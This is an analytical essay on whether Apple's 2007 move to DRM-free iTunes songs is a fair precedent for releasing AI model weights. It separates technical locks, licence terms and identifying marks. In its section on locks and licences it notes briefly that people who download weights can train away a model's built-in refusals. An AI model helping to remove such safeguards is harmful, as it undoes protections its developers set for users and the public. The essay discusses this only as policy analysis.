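# Apple's 2007 move to DRM-free music as a precedent for releasing AI model weights without usage restrictions

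## What is being compared?

In February 2007 Steve Jobs, then chief executive of Apple, published an open letter calling for an end to copy protection on downloaded music. At the end of May, Apple's iTunes Store, which the company called the most popular online music store in the world, began selling part of its catalogue without copy protection. Each unprotected file still contained its buyer's name.

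Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a decision that looks similar to Apple's. They can keep a model on their own servers and control who uses it, or they can publish it for anyone to download. A developer who leans towards publishing may still hope to trace the copies, much as Apple sold songs without DRM but labelled them. The usefulness of the comparison to such a developer depends first on what Apple removed in 2007 and what it kept.

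### A protected song

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts a file to the devices or uses its seller has authorised. Apple built its DRM system, FairPlay, for the iTunes Store, which opened in 2003, because most record companies would not license their songs for sale online without such protection.

At the start of 2007, Apple sold songs from the catalogue of EMI, a British record company, for 99 cents each. Apple sent the buyer an encrypted file, which software could turn back into music only with the right key. The buyer's machine needed that key to play the song, so Apple's software hid it there. Jobs (2007) wrote in *Thoughts on Music* that nobody had ever built a DRM system that did not depend on keeping secrets of this kind. The buyer could play the song on up to five authorised computers and any number of iPods, Apple's portable players, but not on another company's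 portable player.

FairPlay restricted who could play a song but did not stop anyone from copying the file. A buyer could e-mail a perfect copy to a friend, but the friend's computer had no key to play it. The restriction worked only as long as FairPlay's secret stayed secret. Outsiders broke FairPlay a few times, and Apple repaired each breach by updating the store, the iTunes program and the software inside the iPods, which it could do because it ran all of them.

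On 30 May 2007 Apple launched iTunes Plus, which sold songs without DRM, starting with EMI's catalogue (Apple, 2007). Each song cost $1.29 and had a bit rate of 256 kilobits per second. The version with DRM stayed on sale at 99 cents and 128 kilobits per second. A customer who paid the extra 30 cents may therefore have wanted the better sound, the lack of DRM or both.

### A released model

The equivalent of the song is a language model's weights, a very large file of numbers. The model learns by adjusting these billions of values, which store what it has learned. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) likens the code that sets out a model's structure to the blueprint of a building. The weights are more like the furniture, which determines how people can use the place. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model costs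 hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. Recorded music is also expensive to make and cheap to copy, though on a smaller scale, which is one reason to compare the two.

Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means the developer keeps the model's weights on its servers and returns only the answers to users' questions. A question may come from a person typing into an app or from another company's software through an API (application programming interface). Either way, the developer can record the request, refuse it, or cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT work like this.

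An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence terms. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Users run the model on their own computers, so the developer doesn't see their requests. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can reverse such a release. A hosting site can take the file down, but copies remain on other people's disks, and the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Apple had much more control over music protected by FairPlay.

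A hosted model is also less accessible to its users than a FairPlay song was to its buyers. Buyers had the locked song file on their own disks, while users of a hosted model receive only its outputs and never its weights. A developer who goes from hosted access to open weights therefore makes a bigger change than Apple did in 2007, when it unlocked files that its customers already had.

### Lock, licence and mark

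In discussions of both cases, the term "usage restrictions" often covers controls that work in different ways. A technical lock, such as FairPlay, prevents unauthorised use. Licence terms are legal conditions on use or copying, which bind people but do not technically prevent them from breaking the terms. An identifying mark is information in a file or model that shows where it came from or who received it. The mark does not prevent any use by itself. It helps only when someone checks for it afterwards, though knowing that someone might check can make people more careful.

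Apple (2007) used the phrase "usage restrictions" in a narrow sense when it announced the unprotected EMI songs on 2 April. It promised downloads free of "usage restrictions that limit the types of devices or number of computers" on which they would play. Those were the two limits that FairPlay enforced, and the promise covered nothing else. In the same press release, Eric Nicoli, the head of EMI, left out the qualifier and spoke of "no usage restrictions on the music". Apple's help page *Usage rights for iTunes Store purchases* also leaves it out, stating that DRM-free songs "have no usage restrictions".

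Apple's DRM-free songs still came with legal restrictions on their use. Under the current terms and conditions of Apple's media services, customers may use what they buy only for personal, noncommercial purposes. They may keep a DRM-free song on a "reasonable number" of compatible devices that they own or control, and the sale waives none of the copyright owners' rights. DRM would have made a song useless if a customer posted it on a file-sharing network. A customer who posted an iTunes Plus song there shared a working file, but still infringed copyright, as did one who posted a track ripped from a CD.

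Apple added a restriction to its licence at about the time it removed DRM. On the day iTunes Plus went on sale, Gruber (2007), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, noticed a new clause in the store's terms that forbade customers to use their purchases as telephone ringtones. He remarked that Apple had no way to enforce the clause on DRM-free tracks. Customers who made ringtones from those tracks broke the contract, but no technical restriction stopped them.

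The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in 2007 that Apple wrote the buyer's name and e-mail address, unencrypted, into both protected and unprotected songs. With iTunes Plus, Apple therefore removed the technical lock but kept the legal protection and the mark identifying the buyer.

In writing about AI, "usage restrictions" usually means conditions in the licence. Bengio and colleagues set out levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At one level near the open end, anyone can download the weights, data and code "with use restrictions", meaning licence conditions. Under Llama's terms, according to Nobel and colleagues, a company with more than 700 million monthly users must obtain a separate licence from Meta, and everyone else must follow a policy that lists forbidden uses. DeepSeek released R1 on permissive terms that allow commercial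 use and modification. For somebody who has downloaded the files, the difference is only a legal one, because a model runs just as well for a use Meta forbids as for one it permits.

"Releasing weights without usage restrictions" can mean two different decisions. A developer may stop using its servers to control access and let people download the model, which is roughly what Apple did with songs. Or a developer that already offers downloads may remove the conditions from its licence, which Apple never did. A developer that followed Apple's example exactly would publish the weights, keep conditions in the licence, and put an identifying mark in the file.

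Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a common safeguard that does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Developers usually do this before release, so the refusals are built into the weights that people download. Like DRM, the safeguard is part of the file, but it limits what the model will answer, not who can run it. Users who have the weights can also remove the refusals with further training.

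### Origin, recipient and use

Tracing needs the same care, because a developer might want to find out any of several things.

Origin tracing identifies the model a system derives from. In March 2026, users spotted references to Kimi in Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

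Recipient tracing identifies whose copy a file was. VentureBeat reported that, after an unfamiliar model appeared online in January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. A watermark is an identifying mark embedded in the content itself, here the weights, rather than attached to it. Mistral's head did not say that the watermark had exposed the customer, so the case illustrates the purpose of a watermark but does not prove that one works.

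Use tracing means finding out what somebody is doing with a model. The developer of a hosted model can do this by checking its logs of customer requests.

A buyer's name in a song file allows only recipient tracing. It could identify the customer who had bought a track that later turned up on a file-sharing network, but not show that a café owner was playing the track to paying guests. Similarly, a mark in a set of weights might show a developer which company had received that copy, but not whether the company was using it to write advertisements or to break into computers. The developer can log how the model is used only while it runs on the developer's own servers. Publishing the weights therefore removes the developer's one ready means of use tracing, and a mark like Apple's would not restore it.

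### The source of the comparison

An industry letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), prompted the comparison between music and model weights. Fortune (2026) described the signers as a coalition, led by Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, that wanted policymakers to promote open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed by 2 August and read the letter as an attempt to head off any US government move to ban or limit such models. The signers cited the open-source software movement of the 1980s as their precedent and did not mention music.

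The technology writer M.G. Siegler drew that parallel the same month in *Thoughts on "Open" Models*. The 2026 letter reminded Siegler of "Thoughts on Music", mainly as a rallying cry that the industry would find hard to ignore. Jobs had been under pressure, especially in Europe, to open up iTunes. His 2007 letter shifted attention to the record companies, and within two years DRM was gone from the store. Siegler also noted that Jobs spoke for one company, whereas nearly all the large technology firms backed the 2026 letter. OpenAI and Google joined soon after it appeared, but Anthropic and Apple did not. The debate over open models also involves geopolitics, which the dispute over music largely did not, and Siegler judged the stakes to be higher.

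The two letters also differed in their audience and their request. Jobs addressed the record companies, which owned the songs and required DRM. The signers of 2026 addressed a government, though several of them make the models in question and could already publish the weights themselves. The same appeal could succeed in both settings without being equally well justified in both.

Siegler's comparison covers only the rhetoric and the politics. It does not discuss licences, the names in the song files, or whether anyone could trace a copied model. No other published work appears to draw the parallel explicitly, so the detailed comparison here is an argument built from separate evidence about music and AI models. It addresses whether Apple's reasons for giving up DRM on songs also apply to model weights, and whether tracing can replace restriction when a developer gives up control over who runs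 a model.

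## Why did Apple ask for an end to DRM?

Jobs made four main arguments in "Thoughts on Music", his open letter of 6 February 2007. Critics answered that Apple had legal and commercial reasons for the letter that he did not mention. The arguments and the reasons should be considered separately, because a model developer could borrow Apple's arguments without being in a similar position.

### Two keys for each song

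In FairPlay, Apple encrypted the sound in each file with a master key, then encrypted that key and stored it in the same file. Only a second key, the user key, could decrypt the master key. When a customer registered a computer with iTunes, Apple's servers sent the computer the user key. iTunes could then use it to decrypt the master key for each of that customer's songs, and use the master key to decrypt the sound. A customer who had used all five authorisations could authorise a new computer in place of an old one.

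Gasser, Palfrey and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *iTunes*, a case study from Harvard's Berkman Center, that to play a song someone else had bought, a computer needed that buyer's Apple ID and password, and that buyers were unlikely to trust strangers with them.

Customers could also get around FairPlay without hacking it. Apple let them burn their songs to an ordinary audio CD, up to seven times for the same playlist, and they could then copy the disc back to a computer as unprotected files. This took time and slightly reduced sound quality.

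### The labels' terms and Apple's choices

Apple owned no music and licensed most of its songs from Universal, Sony BMG, Warner and EMI, which by Jobs's account controlled the distribution of over 70 per cent of the world's music. These companies required Apple to protect their songs with DRM. If somebody broke FairPlay, Apple's DRM system, and the songs became playable on unauthorised devices, Apple had "only a small number of weeks" to fix the problem before the companies could withdraw their entire catalogues.

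Court evidence later supported Jobs's account of the labels' demands. Customers sued Apple in 2005, claiming that it had used FairPlay to shut out competitors and overcharge for iPods. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2011), in *The Apple iPod iTunes Antitrust Litigation*, recorded as undisputed that most of the labels had required DRM when Apple negotiated with them. Eddy Cue, the executive in charge of iTunes, told the jury about the deadline for repairing breaches of FairPlay, according to Trusted Reviews' *DRM was essential for iPod's success claims Apple's Eddy Cue*. Jobs recalled in a 2011 deposition that Apple had been "very scared" of breaches. But CNNMoney (2014) noted that no major label ever cancelled its contract, and that many observers thought Apple had more bargaining power than the labels. The labels had the right to leave, but by 2007 doing so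 would have meant losing their biggest online shop.

Jobs set out three possible futures. In the first, each company would keep its own closed system. Microsoft's Zune store and Sony's Connect store, like Apple's, already sold songs that played only on the seller's own devices. Jobs defended this arrangement as good enough for customers. In the second, Apple would license FairPlay to its competitors, so that iTunes songs would play on other companies' devices and protected songs from other stores would play on iPods. Jobs rejected this as unsafe. He recommended the third, in which the labels would let every store sell music without DRM, and said Apple would switch "in a heartbeat".

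### Secrets that leak

Jobs first argued that a skilled person could always find the DRM key hidden on a customer's computer. He concluded that DRM would never stop piracy. He also concluded that licensing FairPlay would make leaks more likely, because more people in more companies would know its secrets, and harder to fix, because all of those companies would have to update their stores, programs and players at the same time.

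The evidence supported Steve Jobs's claim that DRM didn't stop piracy. Gasser and colleagues had already explained why DRM can fail even when almost nobody can get around it. Once one person makes an unprotected copy, by breaking the DRM or just by burning a CD, and puts it on a file-sharing network, everyone else can copy that version. Songs released only with FairPlay, Apple's DRM, turned up on these networks within minutes.

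The same researchers thought DRM might still have some smaller uses. It might hinder people who passed discs or hard drives to friends, and it might help copyright owners by limiting how many people could be the first to upload a song. Jobs wrote as if DRM's failure to stop determined copiers meant it had no effect on casual ones.

Jobs's case against licensing was weaker. Microsoft had licensed its Windows Media DRM to many companies, and Jon Lech Johansen, a programmer who had reverse-engineered FairPlay, said that Microsoft's system had suffered no more breaches than Apple's. MacRumors reported his remark in *Reaction to 'Thoughts On Music'* and noted that he was trying to sell DRM compatible with FairPlay, so he had a commercial interest in the question. The history of the DVD supports Jobs, because hackers broke the protection on films by taking apart one licensed program, the Xing player,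 as TidBITS described in *Steve Jobs Blasts DRM*. Neither example shows how quickly a group of licensees could repair a breach, which was Jobs's more specific worry. Cue testified years later that Apple had considered licensing FairPlay but "couldn't find a way to do that and have it work reliably", as Cult of Mac reported.

Jobs had believed for years that DRM could not work. In 2003, the year the store opened, he told Rolling Stone that Apple had warned the labels it did not think anyone could protect digital content. Stereophile's *Is This the End of Copy Protection?* quoted the interview as proof that he had not changed his mind. But this belief cannot by itself explain the letter's timing, because he had held it for almost four years while selling songs with DRM.

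### Twenty billion unlocked songs

Jobs next pointed out that in 2006 online stores worldwide sold under 2 billion songs with DRM, while the music companies sold over 20 billion songs on CDs without it. The labels were already selling more than 90 per cent of their music unprotected, so he saw no benefit to them in protecting the rest.

The percentage matters less than the overlap between the songs sold online and those sold on CD, which were mostly the same. If they had been different, a lock on the online songs might have been worthwhile even if they made up only one per cent of sales. Gasser and colleagues thought that file-sharing networks already held almost every track in the iTunes catalogue, and that most of those copies came from CDs. Removing the lock from a song that anyone could already get unlocked would add very little piracy. A developer applying the same reasoning to a model's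 weights would first have to show that people could already download something comparable.

Jobs overstated one part of this when he wrote that nobody had ever developed a DRM system for the CD. Record companies had tried several copy-prevention schemes. The best known was Sony BMG's, which installed spyware on Windows computers when a customer played a protected disc. TidBITS, which brought up the Sony case, added that the sales figures could equally support adding locks to CDs or removing them from downloads. Locking CDs was a logical option, though the failed schemes had made it impractical.

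Jobs's argument also depended on the market of 2006, when the supply of unprotected music was huge and the supply of protected music was small. He was right about that market, but Gasser and colleagues foresaw that portable players and direct downloads might displace CDs. Far fewer customers would then have an easy way to make the first unprotected copy, and DRM might begin to do some good.

### The price of entry

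Jobs's third argument, for which he offered no figures, was that DRM kept companies out of the business. A store needed expertise and money to create, run and keep repairing a DRM system. Without that burden, he suggested, the labels might see new companies investing in "innovative new stores and players".

Some evidence from the time is consistent with this. The second-largest online music service, eMusic, sold about two million tracks from independent artists without DRM. Amazon had not yet opened a download store, and a former Sony Music lawyer quoted in Stereophile said it was waiting until it could sell music without DRM. But DRM also made subscription services possible. These services let customers listen to anything in the catalogue for a monthly fee, and without DRM, customers could have kept all the music after cancelling. TidBITS pointed out that abolishing DRM would end the subscription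 model, which Apple had always avoided.

Jobs also did not mention Apple's part in keeping competitors off the iPod. In 2004 Apple refused to license FairPlay to RealNetworks, which ran a competing store. That July RealNetworks announced Harmony, which let songs from its store play on iPods anyway. In October Apple released iTunes 4.7 with a new encryption method, and Harmony stopped working on iPods that had the update. In September 2006 iTunes 7.0 prevented any other program from writing to the iPod's song database.

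Apple won in court on both updates. The judge found that iTunes 4.7 was a genuine improvement, because hackers had broken the earlier version and the labels had demanded a fix. He left iTunes 7.0 for trial, and in December 2014 the jury sided with Apple, as Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reported in *Apple wins a unanimous victory in the iTunes antitrust case*. Although the updates were lawful, they weaken the third argument, because a new store could have overcome every difficulty that Jobs described and still had no reliable way to sell protected songs to iPod owners.

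### Twenty-two songs per iPod

In his fourth argument, Jobs responded to the complaint that FairPlay trapped Apple's customers. By the end of 2006 Apple had sold 90 million iPods and 2 billion songs, or about 22 songs per iPod. The most popular model held 1,000 songs, and Jobs cited unnamed research that had found the average iPod nearly full. By those figures, iTunes purchases made up less than 3 per cent of the music on a typical iPod. Jobs found it hard to believe that such a small share could tie anyone to Apple.

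The arithmetic is correct, but 22 is an average over every iPod, including those whose owners had never bought a song. Jobs gave no figures on how purchases were spread among customers. The table divides the same 2 billion songs among smaller groups. The shares in the first column are hypothetical.

| Share of iPods with purchased songs | Songs on each | Share of a 1,000-song player | Cost at 99 cents a song |
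|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 2% | $22 |
| One in two | 44 | 4% | $44 |
| One in four | 89 | 9% | $88 |
| One in ten | 222 | 22% | $220 |

The same overall average can include customers with $22 worth of songs, who could switch to another company's player without much regret, and customers with $220 worth, who had more reason to hesitate.

Dividing by all iPods ever sold lowers the figure further because it includes iPods that had been replaced. A customer who had bought 66 songs and three iPods, each replacing the last, would average 22 songs per iPod but could keep all 66 on the newest one. People who kept buying iPods were also the most likely to have built up a collection that worked on nothing else.

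Jobs used the same figures to show that iPod owners did not depend on the iTunes Store for their music. This was true, but it did not answer the Norwegian Consumer Council, which had complained that songs bought from the store would play only on an iPod. The council's Torgeir Waterhouse objected that Jobs had turned the issue "on its head".

A better defence of Apple, which Jobs did not use, is that customers could burn songs to CD and copy them back, so they could leave Apple without buying their music again. A customer with 222 songs would have needed about a dozen blank discs and a few evenings. In the lawsuit, Roger Noll, the plaintiffs' economist, calculated that iPod buyers had overpaid by $305 million because of the 2006 update, according to Courthouse News. Apple's *Defendant’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) disputed his statistics and objected that the plaintiffs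 had produced no consumer survey and could not name one person whom the update had forced to stay with the iPod. The judge allowed Noll to testify. The jury then found for Apple because it decided that iTunes 7.0 had improved the product, so its verdict did not settle how strong the lock-in was. Most likely, FairPlay was a nuisance to a minority of heavy buyers and hardly affected anyone else.

If so, Apple had less to lose from abolishing DRM than its critics supposed. That bears on why Jobs was willing to propose it.

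### Pressure from Europe

Many commentators in 2007 thought the letter was really meant for European regulators. The Norwegian Consumer Council had complained about iTunes in January 2006. *iTunes service considered illegal in Norway* (2006), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that the country's consumer ombudsman, Bjørn Erik Thon, ruled in June that the store's terms broke Norwegian marketing law. France's parliament approved a law that year to open up closed DRM systems. Apple called the law "state-sponsored piracy", according to *European Countries Up Pressure On iTunes, FairPlay* (2007).

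On 24 January 2007 Thon went further and declared iTunes illegal because its songs would not play on other companies' devices. The legal news service Out-Law reported that consumer groups in Germany and France were joining the Norwegian campaign. The Norwegian Consumer Council said Apple had three options: license FairPlay to any manufacturer that wanted it, develop an open standard with other companies, or give up DRM.

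Jobs published his letter thirteen days later. Two of his three alternatives, licensing and abolition, were on the Norwegian list. He ended by suggesting that Europeans unhappy with DRM should "redirect their energies" towards the music companies. He reminded them that Universal belonged to a French company, EMI was British and a German company owned half of Sony BMG. Engadget's *DRM* (2007) called the letter a thinly veiled attempt to turn Europe's anger on the labels. TidBITS described it as almost certainly a reply to Norway.

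Norway alone could not have forced Apple to act. The declaration was not legally binding and concerned only Norwegian law. Fierce Network's *Ovum Comment*, an analyst's note, judged that losing the Norwegian market would hardly hurt Apple, but that Apple might have to reconsider if France and Germany followed. Apple had until 1 October to open FairPlay to competitors in Norway or face legal action. Jobs's letter won over one French consumer group, which turned its efforts to the labels, but the Norwegians continued their case against Apple.

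Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, later took some of the credit for the end of DRM, listing the labels' decision to sell unprotected music among its campaign's results in *Special merit prize for Norwegian iTunes campaign*. This is weak evidence that the campaign caused the decision, because the agency was announcing its own award and the labels had other reasons. The Norwegian pressure explains the date and closing passage of the letter better than anything else on record. It does not explain why Apple preferred ending DRM to licensing its own, since either would have satisfied the Norwegians.

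### The iPod's profits

Apple had a business reason for that preference. After the store opened to Windows users in 2003, Phil Schiller, a senior vice president at Apple, said, "The iPod makes money. The iTunes Music Store doesn't." Gasser and colleagues, who quoted him, argued that FairPlay helped Apple by creating a barrier for other makers of portable players. If songs from the best-known store would play only on an iPod, the store's customers had a reason to buy one.

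There is direct evidence that some people at Apple wanted to keep this advantage. In May 2004 an EFF writer described asking the head lawyer of the iTunes Music Store, on a panel, whether Apple would drop FairPlay if it could, and the lawyer said no. This is one critic's report of a single answer, but it contradicts what Jobs wrote in 2007. In 2003, when Musicmatch was about to open a store, Jobs told colleagues in an e-mail that they needed to make sure its customers "cannot use iPod", as Bailey of the Associated Press reported from the trial. In another e-mail he demanded that a record executive publicly apologise for praising RealNetworks' work on iPod compatibility, according to Bailey's *Steve Jobs’ video testimony transfixes courtroom*.

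Apple also seems to have put DRM on songs when nobody required it to. Terry McBride, head of the independent Nettwerk Music Group, told the New York Times that Apple insisted on adding FairPlay to tracks his company sold without DRM on eMusic. TidBITS repeated his complaint. It acknowledged that Apple's systems might not have been able to sell songs without DRM at the time, but still challenged Apple to do so whenever the rights holders asked.

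All of this explains why Apple would keep its DRM, but abolishing DRM also had advantages for the company. Licensing FairPlay would have let other companies' players use Apple's store, while Apple kept repairing the software for everyone. Abolishing DRM would also have opened the store to other players, but it would have freed Apple from the repairs and the labels' deadlines. Jobs also pointed out that every iPod ever made could play songs without DRM, so every new store that sold them would add to the music available for the iPod. By 2007 the iPod hardly needed protection. The Ovum analyst thought that most people bought it because they liked the device, not because they wanted to use iTunes.

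### The labels' interest in weakening Apple

The record companies had insisted on DRM, and the iPod supported only Apple's, called FairPlay. When EMI agreed to sell music without DRM, Truthdig's *Right Move, Wrong Reasons* explained that this insistence had shifted power from the labels to Apple. A label that wanted iPod owners to shop elsewhere could either persuade Apple to license FairPlay or give up DRM.

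The industry's trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), asked Apple to license FairPlay, its DRM system. The day after the letter, it welcomed "Apple's offer to license FairPlay to other technology companies", although Jobs had made no such offer and had explained why he would not. The RIAA's chairman, Mitch Bainwol, said he had no doubt that a company as sophisticated as Apple could make licensing work. Licensing would have let the labels keep DRM while ending Apple's control over it. Cue complained in his testimony that they "wanted to have their cake and eat it too". The labels had asked Apple to let iPods play music from other stores, but they had pressed it even harder to keep its security tight.

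Rod Schultz, a former Apple engineer who had written part of FairPlay, argued in a 2012 paper that the labels eventually gave up DRM because they feared the leverage Apple had gained from combining iTunes, FairPlay and the iPod, not because they hated DRM. Selling unlocked songs was the lesser evil. He added that Jobs perhaps knew the industry was about to change course and wrote the letter to claim the victory. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Re-thinking Steve Jobs’ Thoughts on Music, 8 years later*, found the theory convincing.

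The order in which the labels dropped DRM supports Schultz's account of their motives. By early 2008 all the major labels allowed Amazon to sell their songs without DRM, but they did not all extend the same terms to Apple until early 2009. A label that had only decided that DRM was useless would have had no reason to make its largest online retailer wait a year. The radio station KCRW gave the same explanation at the time, which was that the labels did not want one shop to dominate negotiations over price and distribution.

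Schultz's suggestion about Jobs, which he qualified with a "maybe", has less evidence behind it. EMI had already tried selling a few singles without DRM, and three days after the letter the Wall Street Journal reported that it was consulting online shops about releasing its whole digital catalogue without DRM. Jobs may well have known about this. But the other majors did not all follow until early 2008, and in February 2007 their trade association was still asking for a DRM licence.

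### Sincere or self-serving

No document has surfaced in which Jobs privately explains why he wrote the letter. The e-mails from the trial were written years before it. He was deposed four years after it, in a lawsuit where Apple's defence rested partly on the labels' demands, and said 74 times in two hours that he did not know, remember or recall. Any account of his motives must therefore be inferred from what Apple did.

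Both sides in court accepted that most of the labels had required DRM. But Apple chose not to share FairPlay with other companies, and the e-mails and the lawyer's answer make it hard to believe that security was the only reason. By early 2007 European regulators were pressing Apple to share FairPlay or remove it, and removing it suited Apple better. The Economist called Jobs's argument "transparently self-serving" and added that it "also happens to be right". Both judgements seem reasonably accurate, at least for what he wrote about piracy and CDs.

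If unlocked songs had led to widespread piracy, the labels and their artists would have borne most of the loss, while Apple went on selling iPods. Some supporters of open-weight models are in a similar position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models as well as to people who run closed ones, so it can profit from a release even if the release turns out badly for others. Self-interest doesn't make such a company wrong, just as it didn't make Jobs wrong about CDs, but it does make the company's enthusiasm weak evidence that releasing a model is safe.

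## What happened to sales and piracy when the labels dropped DRM?

The record companies stood to lose the most if Jobs was wrong about piracy. They dropped DRM one at a time over almost two years, so a researcher could compare DRM-free songs with songs that still had DRM.

### One label at a time

When EMI and Apple announced their DRM-free deal on 2 April 2007, many people suspected an April Fool's joke. Barney Wragg, the EMI executive responsible for the decision, later told Laurina Zhang in an interview that DRM made music cumbersome to use and that no version of it could stop flagrant piracy (Zhang 2014, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*). He also recalled that the other labels stopped inviting him to industry meetings.

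iTunes Plus opened on 30 May with EMI's songs at $1.29 each. Customers who already owned a protected EMI song could replace it for 30 cents. Jobs expected more than half the songs on iTunes to be available without DRM by the end of the year, Apple reported at the launch. For that he needed the other three major labels, and they went to other shops first.

Universal ran a trial from August 2007 to January 2008, selling thousands of songs and albums without DRM through Amazon, Wal-Mart and others, but not through iTunes. A spokesman quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Universal sells songs without DRM* said the company would study demand, prices and piracy. Universal put the same watermark in every buyer's copy. The Los Angeles Times' *Personal identifiers in music* (2007) explained that the watermark let the company tell whether a song on a file-sharing network came from one of these downloads or from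 a CD, but not who had bought it. This was a sensible way to find out whether DRM-free downloads fed piracy. But Zhang, writing seven years later, had no piracy data for the period, so Universal seems not to have published whatever it learned.

Amazon opened a download shop on 25 September 2007 with over 2 million DRM-free songs from EMI, Universal and thousands of smaller labels (Amazon, 2007). Most cost between 89 and 99 cents, while Apple charged $1.29 for DRM-free songs at the same bit rate. In October Apple cut its DRM-free price to 99 cents.

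Warner joined Amazon's shop on 27 December. Warner's chairman, Edgar Bronfman Jr., had earlier insisted that intellectual property "deserves some measure of protection", but its head of digital strategy, Michael Nash, said in Amazon's announcement that letting customers play their music on any device "will only encourage more sales of music" (Amazon, 2007). Sony BMG followed in January 2008, and Amazon became the only shop with DRM-free MP3s from all four majors (Amazon, 2008).

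Apple had to wait another year for all four major labels to sell songs without DRM on iTunes. It announced the change on 6 January 2009 in *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store* (2009). Eight million of the store's 10 million songs were available without DRM immediately, and the rest were due by the end of March. From April, songs would cost 69 cents, 99 cents or $1.29, depending on what the labels charged Apple, so the labels gained some influence over prices at about the time they gave up DRM. Customers still had to pay 30 cents per song to remove DRM from earlier purchases, or about $67 for 222 songs.

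### The products that kept DRM

The 2009 announcement applied only to songs that customers bought to keep. Apple kept DRM on the television episodes and films it sold and on the films it rented. According to Zhang, film and video-game companies wanted stricter DRM in the years that followed, although some book publishers had begun to remove it.

Music subscriptions also kept DRM. Subscribers to Apple Music, which launched in 2015, can download songs to a phone, but FairPlay, Apple's DRM, stops the songs from playing when the subscription ends.

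The music labels dropped DRM only on purchased downloads, which competed with DRM-free CDs. Film downloads had no DRM-free competitor because the studios had also encrypted DVDs. Hosted access to an AI model is more like a music subscription than a purchased song, and the labels never dropped DRM on subscriptions.

### EMI's albums against the rest

EMI dropped DRM on iTunes almost two years before the other majors, so Zhang could use the other majors' albums to estimate how EMI's would have sold if it had kept DRM. She listed 4,063 artists signed to the four companies, picked 900 at random and collected their complete discographies. She then excluded albums released after the change, which left 5,864 albums by 634 artists. About 17 per cent of the albums were EMI's. The sales figures came from Nielsen SoundScan, which records purchases at more than 14,000 American shops and online stores.

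Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose EMI's albums sold 100 copies a month online before EMI dropped DRM and 132 after, while the other labels' albums went from 100 to 120. EMI's sales rose by 32 per cent, but judging by the other labels, they would have risen by 20 per cent anyway. EMI therefore sold 10 per cent more than expected, 132 copies instead of 120.

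With thousands of albums and many months of sales, Zhang made the same comparison by regression. In simplified form, her equation is:

log(online sales + 1) = album effect + month effect + β × (EMI album after April 2007) + controls

The album effect accounts for anything about an album that stays the same, such as its genre, and the month effect for anything that affects all albums alike, such as Christmas or the growth of downloading. The controls include the album's CD sales that month. β measures how much better EMI's albums did after the change, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. Zhang's preferred estimate of β was 0.099, or about 10 per cent. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 3 to 18 per cent, so we can be much more confident that there was a gain than about how large it was.

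Wragg told Zhang that EMI's digital sales had risen by about 10 per cent when it removed DRM, which Zhang noted was close to her own result. This supports her result less than it appears to, because Wragg seems to have meant a simple rise from one period to the next in a growing market, while Zhang estimated the gain beyond what other labels achieved.

This kind of comparison can mislead if one group was already pulling ahead, because the earlier trend gets counted as an effect of the change. To check for this, Zhang estimated the gap between EMI and the others in each of the seven quarters before April 2007 and the seven after. Before the change, the gap averaged about 22 per cent in EMI's favour, with no clear upward trend. It was 30 per cent in the first quarter afterwards and about 43 per cent a year later. Over all seven later quarters it averaged 32 per cent, ten percentage points more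 than before.

The check is reassuring about the months just before the change but less so about earlier years. Zhang measured each gap relative to the period before mid-2005, so the 22 per cent means EMI's albums had already gained on the others while all of them still had DRM. Something other than DRM could therefore move EMI's relative sales by twice as much as the effect she was looking for.

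Zhang's estimate has another problem, which probably made it too low. She treated the other major labels' albums as protected until April 2009, but Amazon had been selling many of them without DRM since late 2007, and Apple since January 2009. If those albums also benefited from losing DRM, comparing EMI's albums with them would understate the benefit. Zhang could not tell which albums Amazon had. She expected little effect because iTunes had the most complete coverage of albums, and she pointed out that EMI's sales had jumped before Amazon's shop opened.

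### Obscure albums gained and hits did not

The average does not show the large difference between popular and obscure albums. Zhang grouped the albums by how many copies each had sold in its first three years. Some of her groups overlap. The percentages below are converted from her estimates in the same way as before.

| Copies sold in first three years | Albums in the comparison | Change in EMI's online sales |
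|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | 346 | −8% (not significant) |
| Over 500,000 | 581 | −1% (not significant) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1,027 | −1% (not significant) |
| Under 100,000 | 1,932 | +24% |
| Under 50,000 | 1,530 | +27% |
| Under 25,000 | 1,177 | +30% |

The final version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, which the journal Management Science published online in 2016, reports a 40 per cent gain for lower-selling albums. It still reports a 10 per cent gain overall and no benefit for top sellers.

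Zhang found no benefit for albums that had sold over a million copies, but dropping DRM could still have affected their sales. The range around her estimate runs from a loss of about a third to a gain of almost a quarter, and she acknowledged that easier piracy might have hurt them. This uncertainty matters commercially because these albums accounted for 69 per cent of all sales in her sample, compared with 2 per cent for albums that had sold under 50,000 copies.

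Zhang calculated that EMI sold about 815,000 extra albums, worth over $8 million at $10 each. Her total includes small and medium sellers but leaves out albums that had sold more than 500,000 copies, for which her estimate was slightly negative. It also counts only online sales, so a customer who bought the download instead of the CD would add to her total without adding much, if anything, to EMI's income.

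She attributed the pattern to discovery. People already knew the hits from the radio, but a friend's copy of an obscure album might introduce them to an artist they had never heard, and they might then buy more of that artist's music.

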